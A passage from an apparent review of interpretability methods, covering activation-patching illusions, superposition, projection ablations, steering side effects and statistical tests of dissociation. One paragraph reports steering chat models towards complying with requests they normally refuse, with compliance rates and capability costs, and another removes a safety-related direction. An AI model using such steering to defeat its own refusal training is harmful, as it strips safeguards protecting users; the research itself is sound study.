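| Remove v by projection | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 |

Patching v changes the output to 5, as if v carried the input, although the third unit still holds 1. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from the first unit and writes part of it into the second, which is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant pathway. The last two rows show that an ablation would not expose the problem. Removing v reduces the output to 0 for every input, just as deleting the third unit does, so patching and ablation would both wrongly suggest that v carries the input.

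To look for the same effect in a real model, Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on choosing between "Mary" and "John". They searched for a direction that encodes the order of the two names, first in a feed-forward block that seemed to contribute little to the task and then in the running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured what percentage of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. At 100%, the model on average has no preference, and above 100% it on average prefers the wrong name.

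| What they patched | Feed-forward block | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its component that the next stage can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only its component that the next stage ignores | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, removing the component that the block's output weights ignore eliminated most of the direction's effect. Patching the whole block slightly increased the margin. In the running total, the direction worked almost as well without the ignored component, and patching the whole running total had a similar effect. Makelov and colleagues therefore don't reject patching, but recommend looking for directions in the running total, because all earlier information at a given word must pass through it, and confirming the results by other means.

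### A dispute about the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the results are facts about how networks represent information, not illusions. Activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so even a good direction may have an ignored component. Some of these researchers helped develop distributed alignment search, the method that found these directions.

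Wu and colleagues' main example is the third unit of the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the genuine carrier. Its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does affect it. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching only the second part from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. By Makelov and colleagues' test, the genuine carrier would then count as an illusion.

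The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its shortened length. Patching along a direction normally starts by rescaling it to length 1, which gives an output of 5, so the third unit passes. But v also passes, because the component of v that affects the output lies along the same line. Without rescaling, v gives 2.6 and looks more like the real carrier than the third unit does. The test cannot identify the real carrier in this network either way, which supports the reply's conclusion but not its calculation.

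Wu and colleagues also object that the direction in the feed-forward block reversed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that losing half the margin may mean little, since a model whose probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 has lost half its margin without changing its answer. GPT-2 Small's average margin was much larger, at about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and losing 46.7% of it would leave odds of about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with an effect of this size could together reverse the choice.

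The reply is more convincing about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues found directions that made GPT-2 XL give a false location for a landmark. They fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the answer from the other prompt, and would probably fail on any new pair.

The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for the order of the names, they reversed the choice in 70% of cases by patching the running total and in 4% by patching the block. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true explanation, and that the block might contain two meaningful subspaces that normally cancel out. They consider this unlikely, partly because they still found effective directions after replacing the block's weights with random ones, and those directions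 cannot reflect anything the block had learned. Whatever the effect is called, finding which parts the undamaged network uses for an ability requires excluding routes that are inactive on ordinary inputs.

### Activations outside the normal range

Later work has made this problem easier to measure but has not settled what to call it. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that dormant directions by definition do not vary across ordinary inputs. A patch that changes one therefore produces an activation outside the network's normal range.

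Patching can produce an activation outside the network's normal range even when both original activations are normal. Suppose a network's activations always lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues found activations outside the normal range with three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search.

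Some departures are harmless because they have no effect on later layers. Others switch on units that are inactive on every normal input, or change the network's behaviour only in certain contexts. In one of their invented networks, a patch makes the network choose class A, as intended, but also makes it more sensitive to a context signal that favours class C. After the patch, a signal between 0.75 and 1 produces C, though it would normally be too weak to do so. A researcher who tested only contexts with weaker signals would miss this side effect. Similarly, an intervention on one ability could appear to leave another intact until someone tried different prompts.

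As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues search for a direction using a penalty that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations that should have the same content. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty kept patched activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. On artificial data, directions found with the penalty also worked better on a new set of classes. A patch may still open a hidden route, and Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell harmful departures from natural activations from harmless ones.

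Banning every unusual activation would be too strict. The beaker experiment depended on a combination of activations that came from no single text. It was less vulnerable to dormant pathways because the researchers swapped the activations of a chosen description rather than searching for a direction that produced the desired output.

### Maps that can make any network fit

The danger grows with the freedom of the search. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied tests that, like those in the BlackboxNLP competition, check whether swapping activations changes the output as a simple algorithm predicts. Before the swap, researchers transform the activations with a map that is supposed to isolate each of the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect match exists between any network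 and any algorithm for the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm can be matched to the order of the layers.
- The network solves the task.

This is roughly because an unrestricted map can identify which inputs produced the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and output an activation that makes the network give that answer. The map then performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

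This also happened in practice. Sutter and colleagues took a task like GPT-2 Small's choice between two names and tested an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, they matched the algorithm perfectly to Pythia language models that had random weights and could not do the task. With linear maps, they came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model, and the match improved during training much as the model's performance did. The proof does not guarantee that researchers can learn such a map from limited data, but the experiments measured success on examples not used to find the map.

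Limiting the search to linear maps, as Saha and colleagues did when they looked for separate subspaces, avoids this problem but assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that small recurrent networks can store sequences non-linearly, but that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model.

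Apparent exceptions can come from looking for the wrong variable. Millière and Buckner describe a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers at first believed it represented the board non-linearly, because they were trying to read whether each square was black or white. Others then found a linear representation of whether each square belonged to the current player or the opponent. When they altered this representation, the network's moves changed to fit the altered board.

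### A test of one part without the other

None of the patching experiments above shows that ability A's part can work without ability B's part, which functional independence requires. To test this, researchers would have to remove B's part and then vary the input to A's part. Suppose A is subject-verb agreement and B is arithmetic. As in the toy model, a positive score means "are" and a negative score means "is". The table gives three invented outcomes.

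| Input supplied to A's part | B's part intact | B's part removed, A independent | B's part removed, A dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "The keys" | 2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| From "The key" | −3 | −3 | −0.1 |

The model chooses the right verb in all six cases, so accuracy would not distinguish the outcomes. But changing the input shifts the score by 5 if A's part is independent of B's, and by only 0.2 if it depends on B's. To support the claim, the shift should stay about as large after the removal.

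Several precautions follow from the other experiments. The researchers should remove any backup that could stand in for B's part. As a control, they should take the input from a different sentence whose subject has the same number, which should leave the verb unchanged. They should use simple maps and separate prompts to choose the parts, and check that the activations stay within their normal range.

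Quirke does not report an experiment of this kind, and neither do Makelov, Wu or their colleagues. Kisako and colleagues came closest when they kept an arithmetic circuit and corrupted everything around it. Their experiment tested for a specific answer, but the parts that handle language were still active and could have supplied some of the circuit's input.

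## What follows when two abilities share an activation direction

Projecting a direction out of an activation deletes everything that lies along it, including information the researchers meant to keep. If a model's direction for grammatical number points partly the same way as its direction for sentiment (how favourable a text is), removing the first can weaken the second. The damage depends on how later layers use the activation, so the cosine of the angle between the two directions (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite) is not enough to show whether the two abilities are separable.

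### More features than dimensions

A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. Activations in Llama 2-7B have 4,096 dimensions, and a language model probably represents far more features than that. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it forces some of the features' directions to overlap. The overlap causes interference, which means that a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up any other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to it.

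Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, give a very small example. A network stores two features, each either 0 or 1, in a single number:

h = f₁ − f₂

A later layer recovers f₁ as the positive part of h and f₂ as the positive part of −h. This fails only when both features are active, because h is then 0 and the layer recovers neither. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on one input in 10,000. The layer needs a nonlinear step that discards negative values, because a purely linear reading of h leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

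Superposition does not force any two directions to overlap by much. For d features in m dimensions, the largest cosine between two of them, ignoring its sign, must be at least

√((d − m) / (m(d − 1))).

For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, this overlap is only about 0.015, but many small overlaps can add up to substantial interference. If every pair overlapped by exactly this amount and 100 other features were active at strength 1 with random signs, their combined interference would typically be about 0.15. If all the others were active, it would be about 4.8, which would swamp a feature of strength 1. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at a time.

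A shortage of dimensions does not explain a cosine of 0.3 or 0.8 between two directions. Shi and colleagues report that in small trained networks, features that rarely occur together can point in opposite directions, while features that often occur together can point in similar directions and help the network reconstruct each other. A large cosine may therefore reflect which things occur together in the training texts, and need not mean that two abilities use the same machinery.

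### What a projection removes

Suppose an activation contains an amount a of grammatical number and an amount b of sentiment:

x = a r + b f

Here r and f are directions of length 1, and c = r·f is their cosine. The reading along r is a + bc, so removing r gives

x' = x − r(r·x) = b(f − c r).

Nothing of a is left. A reading of sentiment along f is now

f·x' = b(1 − c²).

This keeps 91% of sentiment's own signal if c = 0.3, but only 36% if c = 0.8.

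The calculation assumes that later layers read sentiment along f, but training may lead them to read it along another direction. Before the removal, the reading along f is b + ac, which mixes sentiment with grammatical number. In an example with r = (1, 0) and f = (0.8, 0.6), c is 0.8, and favourable texts (b = 1) have either a plural subject (a = 2) or a singular one (a = −2).

| Favourable text | Activation | Sentiment read along f | Sentiment read along (0, 1) |
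|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subject | (2.8, 0.6) | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Singular subject | (−1.2, 0.6) | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Either, after removing r | (0, 0.6) | 0.36 | 0.6 |

A layer that read along f would take the text with a singular subject for an unfavourable one, even in the intact network. A layer that reads along (0, 1), which is perpendicular to r, gets 0.6 every time, and removing r makes no difference to it. For any reading direction w,

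w·x' = w·x − (w·r)(r·x).

The change in the reading is the component of w along r multiplied by the component of the activation along r. If w·r = 0, the reading does not change, however large the cosine between r and f.

A reading direction at right angles to r picks up only √(1 − c²) of the sentiment signal, or 60% in the example, so random noise in the activation matters more. Avoiding every other feature in this way also becomes impossible once features outnumber dimensions. In a plane, for instance, no direction is perpendicular to two features unless they lie on the same line. Some linear readings in a network with superposition must therefore partly pick up other features, but the cosines between features do not show which readings do.

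The opposite mistake is to infer from a cosine of 0 that removing r is harmless. Suppose f = (0, 1) is perpendicular to r = (1, 0), but a later layer reads along w = (0.6, 0.8). For the activation (2, 1), removing r lowers the reading from 2 to 0.8. The layer may be doing something that requires both number and sentiment. Or the reading along r may usually be close to 2, so that the layer treats it as a constant. Mean ablation along r can reveal the second possibility. If μ is the average reading along r, the formula becomes

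w·x' = w·x − (w·r)(r·x − μ).

If r·x is always close to μ, almost nothing changes.

Small overlaps can also have large effects when the activation has a large component along r. Shi and colleagues describe a sparse autoencoder feature for the word "short" in Gemma-2-2B. The feature's cosine with the direction a classifier used to detect the initial letter S was only 0.12. By the formula 1 − c², removing a direction at that angle should reduce the signal by 1.4%. But deleting the feature cut the model's margin for naming the word's first letter by more than 6, while deleting any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. The effect vanished when researchers removed the classifier's direction from the feature, which shows that the small overlap was responsible.

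Experiments that edit a network's weights instead of its activations offer a parallel. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) describes attempts to remove single skills from robot-control models by subtracting the weight changes associated with each skill. These changes were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.013 to 0.014 in every set of tasks compared. Yet success on the skills that were supposed to survive ranged from 5.8% to 61.7%. The removals were least selective where the skills shared behaviours.

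### Nonlinear steps after the removal

All these formulas describe a single linear readout. Most of what a network does with an activation also involves nonlinear steps, which can hide the damage or make it worse.

Shi and colleagues discuss three features in a plane, with directions 120° apart, so each pair has a cosine of −0.5. The network reads each feature along its own direction and discards negative values. When one feature is active at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the network recovers it exactly despite the overlap. The table extends this example by removing the first feature's direction.

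| Active features | Readings of features 1, 2 and 3 | Readings after removing direction 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, removing direction 1 seems to leave features 2 and 3 usable. Each keeps 75% of its strength, as 1 − c² predicts, so a later layer that only checks whether a reading is above zero would still detect them, but one with a threshold of 0.8 would not. When features 1 and 2 are both active, the removal strengthens feature 2. When features 2 and 3 are both active, it deletes both, because their directions add up to exactly the opposite of direction 1. A test set in which 2 and 3 never occurred together would not reveal this deletion.

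Nonlinear edits can also separate features that no projection can. If h = f₁ − f₂, the two features lie on one line with a cosine of −1, so projecting out that line deletes both. Setting h to zero only when it is positive deletes the first and keeps the second. The same edit would work on a neuron whose positive and negative activations have unrelated functions. Even perfect overlap therefore shows only that projection cannot separate two features.

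### Shared, overlapping and redundant directions

Suppose researchers remove direction r because ability A uses it, and then measure ability B. Direction r may be the only one B uses, or it may just overlap with B's direction. B may also need only one of several redundant directions that include r, or it may not use r at all. The table shows how much of B's signal would be left in each case if the researchers also tried removing everything else that carries B.

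| Removed | B uses only r | B's direction overlaps r (c = 0.6) | B needs any one of r and two others | B never uses r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0% | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Everything else that carries B | 100% | 36% | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Removing r alone cannot distinguish the last two columns, or the last three if 64% of the signal is enough for correct answers. The second row distinguishes them, but researchers first have to find everything else that carries B.

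Several directions can carry the same information without being redundant in this sense. If three perpendicular directions always carry the same value b, the activation b(r₁ + r₂ + r₃) moves along a single diagonal line. That line has a cosine of 0.58 with each direction, so removing one direction leaves two-thirds of the signal read along the line, while removing the diagonal leaves none. This is ordinary overlap. The directions are redundant only if later layers need just one of them, whichever it is, for example because three neurons each read a different direction and a signal from any of the three is enough.

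In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama 2-7B's information about one attribute of a city or other entity can be separated from its information about the others. They searched for a subspace that carried one attribute, such as a city's continent, and patched it. Patching the continent subspace from Tokyo into a prompt about Paris should make the model place Paris in Asia but still give French as its language. In one comparison, patching the continent subspace also changed the model's answer about the city's timezone 62% of the time.

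When Huang and colleagues added a penalty for changing other attributes, the search found much cleaner subspaces for most pairs. It separated language from continent, but not country from language or latitude from longitude. All five search methods that used labelled examples had trouble separating the same pairs, so the difficulty probably comes from the model rather than from any one method.

Those two pairs may be hard to separate for different reasons. A city's country largely determines its language, so the model might store the country and work out the language from it, in which case it uses one direction for both. Latitude does not determine longitude, and Huang and colleagues chose the pair because the two are only weakly related, but both call for the same kind of answer. Separation also depended on the layer. For the country attribute, the share of other attributes that stayed the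 same after a swap rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so testing only layer 8 would have made the attributes seem more entangled than they are at later layers.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found evidence of redundancy in how Gemma-3-4B represents whoever is speaking, whether that is the default assistant, an assigned role such as an English teacher, or a character in a story. They used sparse autoencoders to find features associated with each. In a preliminary check, for which they give no figures, ablating a single feature "rarely changed the behavior" they knew it was tied to. They suggest two reasons. The autoencoder may have split one representation into several features, so ablating one leaves the others. The model can also read the same information at several words in the text, so it can recover at one position what researchers deleted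 at another.

Shi and colleagues describe an extreme case of splitting. In GPT-2 Small, a sparse autoencoder spread one binary fact, the order of two names in a sentence, over at least ten features. Each feature responded to a small, mostly separate group of prompts. Deleting one feature could affect at most its own group, so it would barely change an average over all prompts.

Danilov and colleagues therefore added and subtracted features instead of ablating them, since an added signal has an effect even if other features carry the same information. But a strong push can easily produce a visible change whether or not the network normally uses the direction. When they applied equally strong pushes in 50 random directions at each of three layers, 36, 30 and 20 of these produced effects consistent enough to pass the same test as the real features. Most of the effects were incoherent, and none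 made the model behave more like its default assistant, whereas some real features did.

They also tried to separate overlap from a feature's own effect. To measure how far each feature moved the model from its assistant voice towards a role, they used a direction running from one to the other. A feature can move an activation along this direction simply because the two overlap. So they measured the shifts that 40 random features produced, fitted a line that predicts the shift from the cosine, and subtracted the prediction:

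active shift = observed shift − (β × cosine + β₀)

For the 11 features judged most important, the largest active shift in any layer was between 1.0 and 3.7 times the spread among the random features. Values near the top of that range are strong evidence of an effect beyond overlap, but a value of 1.0 is not, since many random features would score as high. The same correction would be useful in ablation experiments. If removing r weakens B no more than removing random directions at the same angle to B's direction does, overlap is enough to explain the damage.

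Removing several directions together partly addresses redundancy. In one experiment in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), a model performed a task it had learned from examples in the prompt. Deleting nine selected features together lowered its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Deleting nine other features that were active about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

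Without such a joint removal, a partial effect is hard to interpret. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports ablating a direction associated with a response pattern called derailing. In two test sets of 50 prompts each, derailments fell from 21 to 9 and from 23 to 5, while removing a random direction left 19 and 23. The direction clearly matters, but redundant directions, a poorly estimated direction or a nonlinear representation could each explain the remaining derailments. The ablation also changed the wording of every response, including those whose classification stayed the same.

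### How much damage a change in one direction does

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, propose a way to measure side effects. Steering means changing an activation's reading along one direction to change what a model does, and removing the direction is the special case in which the new reading is zero. They define collateral damage as the average squared change along all other features' directions. If Δ is the difference between the new activation and the old one, this is

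damage = average of (f·Δ)² = ΔᵀΣΔ,

where the matrix Σ summarises how the features' directions are distributed. Nobody has a list of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ from the activations that ordinary text produces. Directions along which activations are usually large then count for more. If the average squared reading is 9 along one axis and 1 along another, and the two readings are uncorrelated, a step of the same length does nine times as much damage along the first.

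For a projection, Δ = −r(r·x), so under this definition the damage on one input is (r·x)² times the average squared reading along r. The average damage over inputs is therefore the square of that average squared reading. If activations extended twice as far along r, removing that direction would do 16 times the damage.

Nguyen and colleagues steered four chat models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters towards complying with requests that the models normally refuse. They then measured the effect on six unrelated abilities, including mathematics and common-sense reasoning. In Gemma-2-9B, adding a vector to the activations made the model comply with 30% to 40% of requests but reduced performance on the unrelated tasks by 10% to 20%. Rotating the activations within a fixed plane preserved performance but worked on fewer than 10% of requests. In Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on all six tasks fell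 as the measure of damage rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9.

Those correlations are less informative than they look. Each data point is a steering method at a particular strength, and stronger steering moves the activation further and harms the model more, so almost any measure of how far the activation moved would correlate with accuracy. The estimate of Σ also includes the steered direction, so part of the intended change counts as damage.

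A better test of the weighting is to compare two methods that differ in little else. Nguyen and colleagues' method searches for the activation with the least weighted damage, while a simpler one rotates the activation straight towards the target. Both preserve the activation's length. Averaged over all strengths, their accuracy differed by at most about a third of a percentage point on any of the four models. Most of the advantage over adding a vector may come from preserving length, and little from knowing which directions do more damage when changed.

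The size of activations along a direction is an uncertain guide to whether later layers use it. Shi and colleagues describe one case in which the highest-variance direction in part of a network had almost no effect when researchers replaced its value with one from another input. In another experiment, one component held only 6% to 7% of the variance of a model's concept vectors. Swapping that component between two concepts put the new concept among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, while swapping the rest of the vector did so 5% of the time. To predict damage to a particular ability, researchers need to know that ability's reading directions.

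### Directions that depend on how researchers estimate them

Comparing "the direction for A" and "the direction for B" by cosine also assumes that each ability has one direction and that researchers have found it. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this assumption with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one tendency, such as whether the model would prefer $10 now or $100 after a week. For each set, Braun recorded the layer 13 activations of Llama 2-7B-Chat on 250 questions with each of the two answers filled in, then averaged the differences to get a steering vector. Braun then added this vector to the activations on 500 new questions.

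On average, the vectors moved the model towards the intended answer, but on about a third of the questions they moved it away. This share ranged from 3% in the best set of questions to 50% in the worst. Vectors tended to work better when the individual differences between training activations pointed the same way as their average, and when the activations for the two answers were well separated along that average direction.

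An invented example shows why the first of these matters for removals too. Suppose two questions give the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). Their average is (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.98 with that average. Two other questions give (1, 3) and (1, −3), which have the same average but a cosine of only 0.32 with it. Projecting out (1, 0) shrinks the first pair of differences to 20% of their length but the second pair only to 95%, so almost everything that distinguishes the two answers remains in the second case. A researcher who found that the tendency also remained might conclude that it does not depend on the direction, when the direction was just a poor summary of the tendency.

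Braun also computed the vectors using seven variations of the prompts. Vectors for the same tendency had cosines as low as 0.07 and as high as 0.86, yet they worked about equally well on average. Some cosines were low because Braun recorded some activations just before the model's answer and others just after it, when the model is computing something different. But cosines fell as low as 0.25 even among vectors recorded after the answer. The seven kinds of vector tended to succeed on the same sets of questions, but often on different questions within a set. The vectors seem to be different partial descriptions of one tendency, at least in this older model.

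The fitting method can have a similar effect. In the derailing study, the direction was fitted twice, on different halves of the data. Taking the difference between average activations gave two directions with a cosine of 0.82. A form of regression gave two with a cosine of only 0.29, although they picked out derailing responses in new data about equally well. A researcher who had been told that the two regression directions belonged to different abilities would have seen their low cosine as good evidence that the abilities were distinct.

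Sparse autoencoders can also combine information that the network stores separately. Deleting the feature for "short" in Gemma-2-2B harmed spelling because of what Shi and colleagues call absorption. Let w₁ be the direction for "begins with S" and w₂ the direction for the word "short", and suppose they are perpendicular. On the word "short", the activation is w₁ + w₂. An autoencoder can describe this with two active features, w₁ and w₂, or with a single feature whose direction is w₁ + w₂. Both descriptions are exact, but training penalises each active feature, so it favours the second. Deleting the feature labelled "short" then also deletes the information about the first letter.

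Ablating an autoencoder feature may have no effect even when its direction closely matches one the network uses. Shi and colleagues discuss an experiment with an artificial network whose true features were known. Of 22 features that an autoencoder had matched with a cosine above 0.90, two had no causal effect because the autoencoder's version never became active when the true feature was present. In a deliberately degraded autoencoder, up to 17 had no effect. Deleting an inactive feature changes nothing, so the ablation would have wrongly suggested that the network did not use the true feature.

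One response is to compare subspaces instead of single directions, as Saha and colleagues did when they looked for separate subspaces for two tasks. Shi and colleagues report that across repeated training runs of autoencoders on the same model, the directions that changed tended to stay within the same subspaces. If an ability occupies a plane, one run might produce the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Removing (1, 0) would affect the model differently from removing (0.6, 0.8), but removing the whole plane has the same effect whichever pair researchers use to define it.

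## Whether the surviving ability has been shown to survive

Someone who claims that an ablation removed grammatical agreement and spared arithmetic needs evidence for both halves of the claim. Researchers usually report a statistically significant drop in agreement and a drop in arithmetic that was not significant. The arithmetic result can mean that the ability survived, but it can also mean that the test had too few questions to detect a loss, or that the questions were too easy or too hard.

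### When a drop is not significant

Suppose a model answers 100 arithmetic questions before and after an ablation. Ten right answers become wrong and four wrong answers become right, so accuracy falls by 6 percentage points. Researchers also want to know about other questions of the same kind. If b answers out of n get worse and c get better, the standard error of the change is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

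which is 3.7 points here. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side, from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 1. The interval includes zero, so the drop is not significant, but the model may well have lost a good deal of its arithmetic.

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. If the ablation really lowers the score by 6 points, a test with 100 questions will detect a significant drop only about 37% of the time, and a test with 400 questions about 90% of the time.

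Equivalence testing assumes that the ability changed meaningfully unless the data show otherwise. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest change they consider negligible, and claim that the ability survived only if the data rule out anything larger. In the usual version, the whole 90% confidence interval for the change must lie within the margin. The table applies a margin of 3 points to four invented experiments.

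| Questions | Answers that got worse | Answers that got better | Change in points | 90% interval | Significant change? | Within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4 | −6 | −12.1 to 0.1 | No | No |
| 100 | 7 | 7 | 0 | −6.2 to 6.2 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 70 | 70 | 0 | −1.9 to 1.9 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 750 | 650 | −1 | −1.6 to −0.4 | Yes | Yes |

Accuracy did not change in the experiment where seven answers went from right to wrong and seven from wrong to right, but 100 questions are too few to show that arithmetic survived. In the experiment with 10,000 questions, the loss of accuracy is real but too small to matter. An ablation that changes none of the answers in a 30-question test could still change nearly 10% of answers to similar questions.

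The margin should depend on the purpose of the experiment. An engineer whose customers would notice a 3-point loss in arithmetic needs a margin below 3 points. Experimenters should choose it before seeing the results, because a wide enough margin makes any ability look spared.

Neuropsychologists have met a related problem in studying single patients. The conventional criteria for a classical dissociation compare each of the patient's scores with the normal range separately. Suppose a patient's true ability on both tasks is exactly at the cut-off, the score below which only 5% of healthy people fall. Each score then has an even chance of falling below the cut-off. If the random errors in the two scores are independent, half of such patients will fail one task and pass the other, although their two deficits are equal.

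*Wanted* (2003) proposed also requiring that the patient's two scores differ significantly from each other. Crawford and Garthwaite later proposed comparing the difference between the patient's scores with the differences found among healthy people. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations* (2005) simulated patients with equal deficits on both tasks. The conventional criteria produced very high error rates, and adding Crawford and Garthwaite's criterion reduced the error rates to an acceptable level.

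The same check is useful for ablations. If agreement had fallen by 8 points in the experiment where arithmetic fell by 6, with a similar standard error, only the drop in agreement would have been significant. But the two drops would have differed by only 2 points, with a 95% interval from −8 to 12, so the results would not have been evidence that the ablation was selective.

### Questions that are too easy or too hard

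Even a very large test can miss a loss of capability. Suppose that, in Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' formula for capabilities, σ(a(θ − b)), a is 1 and an ablation lowers the capability θ from 6 to 4. How much accuracy falls depends on the difficulty b.

| Questions | Difficulty | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| Moderate | 5 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| Very hard | 10 | 1.8% | 0.2% |

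The same loss of capability lowers accuracy by 46 points on the moderate questions, 4 on the easy ones and less than 2 on the very hard ones, because the easy questions have a ceiling effect and the very hard ones a floor effect. If researchers tested agreement with moderate questions and arithmetic with easy ones, an ablation that weakened both abilities equally would look selective. Adding more easy questions would not help, since the drop in accuracy on them really is small.

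Ceiling effects in a comparison group can also create a dissociation. Some patients seem to have lost the names of living things but not of objects such as tools. Suppose healthy people name 99% of living things, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 95% of tools, with a standard deviation of 4. A patient who names 91% of each is eight standard deviations below average for living things but only one below for tools. The first gap is so large because nearly all healthy people score close to 100% on living things, so their scores vary little. Laws (2005), in *Categories, Controls and Ceilings*, argued that researchers need a healthy control group that scores below ceiling, and found no study of such deficits that met this standard.

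For an ablation, the intact network is the control. Before ablating anything, researchers can choose questions that the network often but not always gets right, and they can match the two abilities for difficulty. It also helps to measure the network's preference for the right answer as well as its accuracy.

### Self-attributions of mind and theory of mind

Safety training discourages chatbots from claiming to be conscious, partly because such claims may encourage delusions in vulnerable users. In people, attributing mental states to oneself is part of theory of mind, so the training might also weaken a model's theory of mind. Kim, Street and colleagues investigated this in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) by removing a safety-related direction from three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

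Each model rated itself from 0 to 10 on whether it was conscious, was sentient, was an agent, was a person and had a soul. After the removal, the rating for consciousness rose by 2.10 on average, and the other four rose by between 1.16 and 2.87. The models also attributed more mind to chatbots, machines, animals and natural things such as the ocean.

Three sets of questions measured theory of mind. MoToMQA tells a story about colleagues at work, then asks whether a statement such as "Arthur wanted to help Marta" is true or false. HI-ToM has characters who move objects between containers and tell each other about it. In one SimpleToM question, Sarah puts a can of soup in her basket. The can contains broken glass, but nothing suggests that she knows this, so the model should predict that she will pay for it. Kim and colleagues found no significant change on any of the three. The standard errors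 in their supplement imply these intervals:

| Test | Questions | Change in points | 95% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA | 70 | +2.38 | −5.0 to 9.7 | −3.8 to 8.5 |
| HI-ToM | 200 | −4.17 | −9.1 to 0.8 | −8.3 to −0.02 |
| SimpleToM | 400 | +0.75 | −2.4 to 3.9 | −1.9 to 3.4 |

Kim and colleagues make a reasonable case that attributing minds is dissociable from theory of mind. Self-attributions rose in all three models, and the overall pattern was the same whether or not the models reasoned in writing before answering. Scores on general knowledge and on factual questions about the MoToMQA stories did not change significantly. Ratings of human minds rose by only 0.74, which suggests that the removal did not simply make the models give higher numbers. But this could be a ceiling effect, because a model that already rates human minds close to 10 cannot go much higher.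 Ratings of physical properties, such as a robot's durability, would be a better control.

Kim and colleagues also compared directions in Llama-3-8B before and after the tuning that turned it into a chatbot. In the last layer, the angle between the directions for safety and for attributing minds grew from 97° to 122°, while the angle between those for safety and for theory of mind shrank from 85° to 77°. Averaged over all 32 layers, the cosine of the angle with safety fell by 0.167 for attributing minds and rose by 0.001 for theory of mind. Kim and colleagues infer that tuning led the model to treat attributing minds as unsafe, without affecting theory of mind. As a control, they asked about physical properties of the same robots and animals, and found no significant change in the cosine. The shift therefore seems to concern minds rather than robots or animals as topics.

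### What the unchanged scores establish

Only SimpleToM passes an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points, but all three benchmarks pass with a margin of 10. The experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 10 points on MoToMQA, 7 on HI-ToM and 4.5 on SimpleToM, so it could easily have missed smaller changes.

The result for HI-ToM is close to significance. Kim and colleagues report p = 0.063, although the standard error in the supplement implies about 0.10. The supplement also corrects for the number of comparisons, which raises the p-value to 0.567. This correction is a sensible guard against false alarms when a paper claims to have found a change, but it only makes a claim of no change easier to support.

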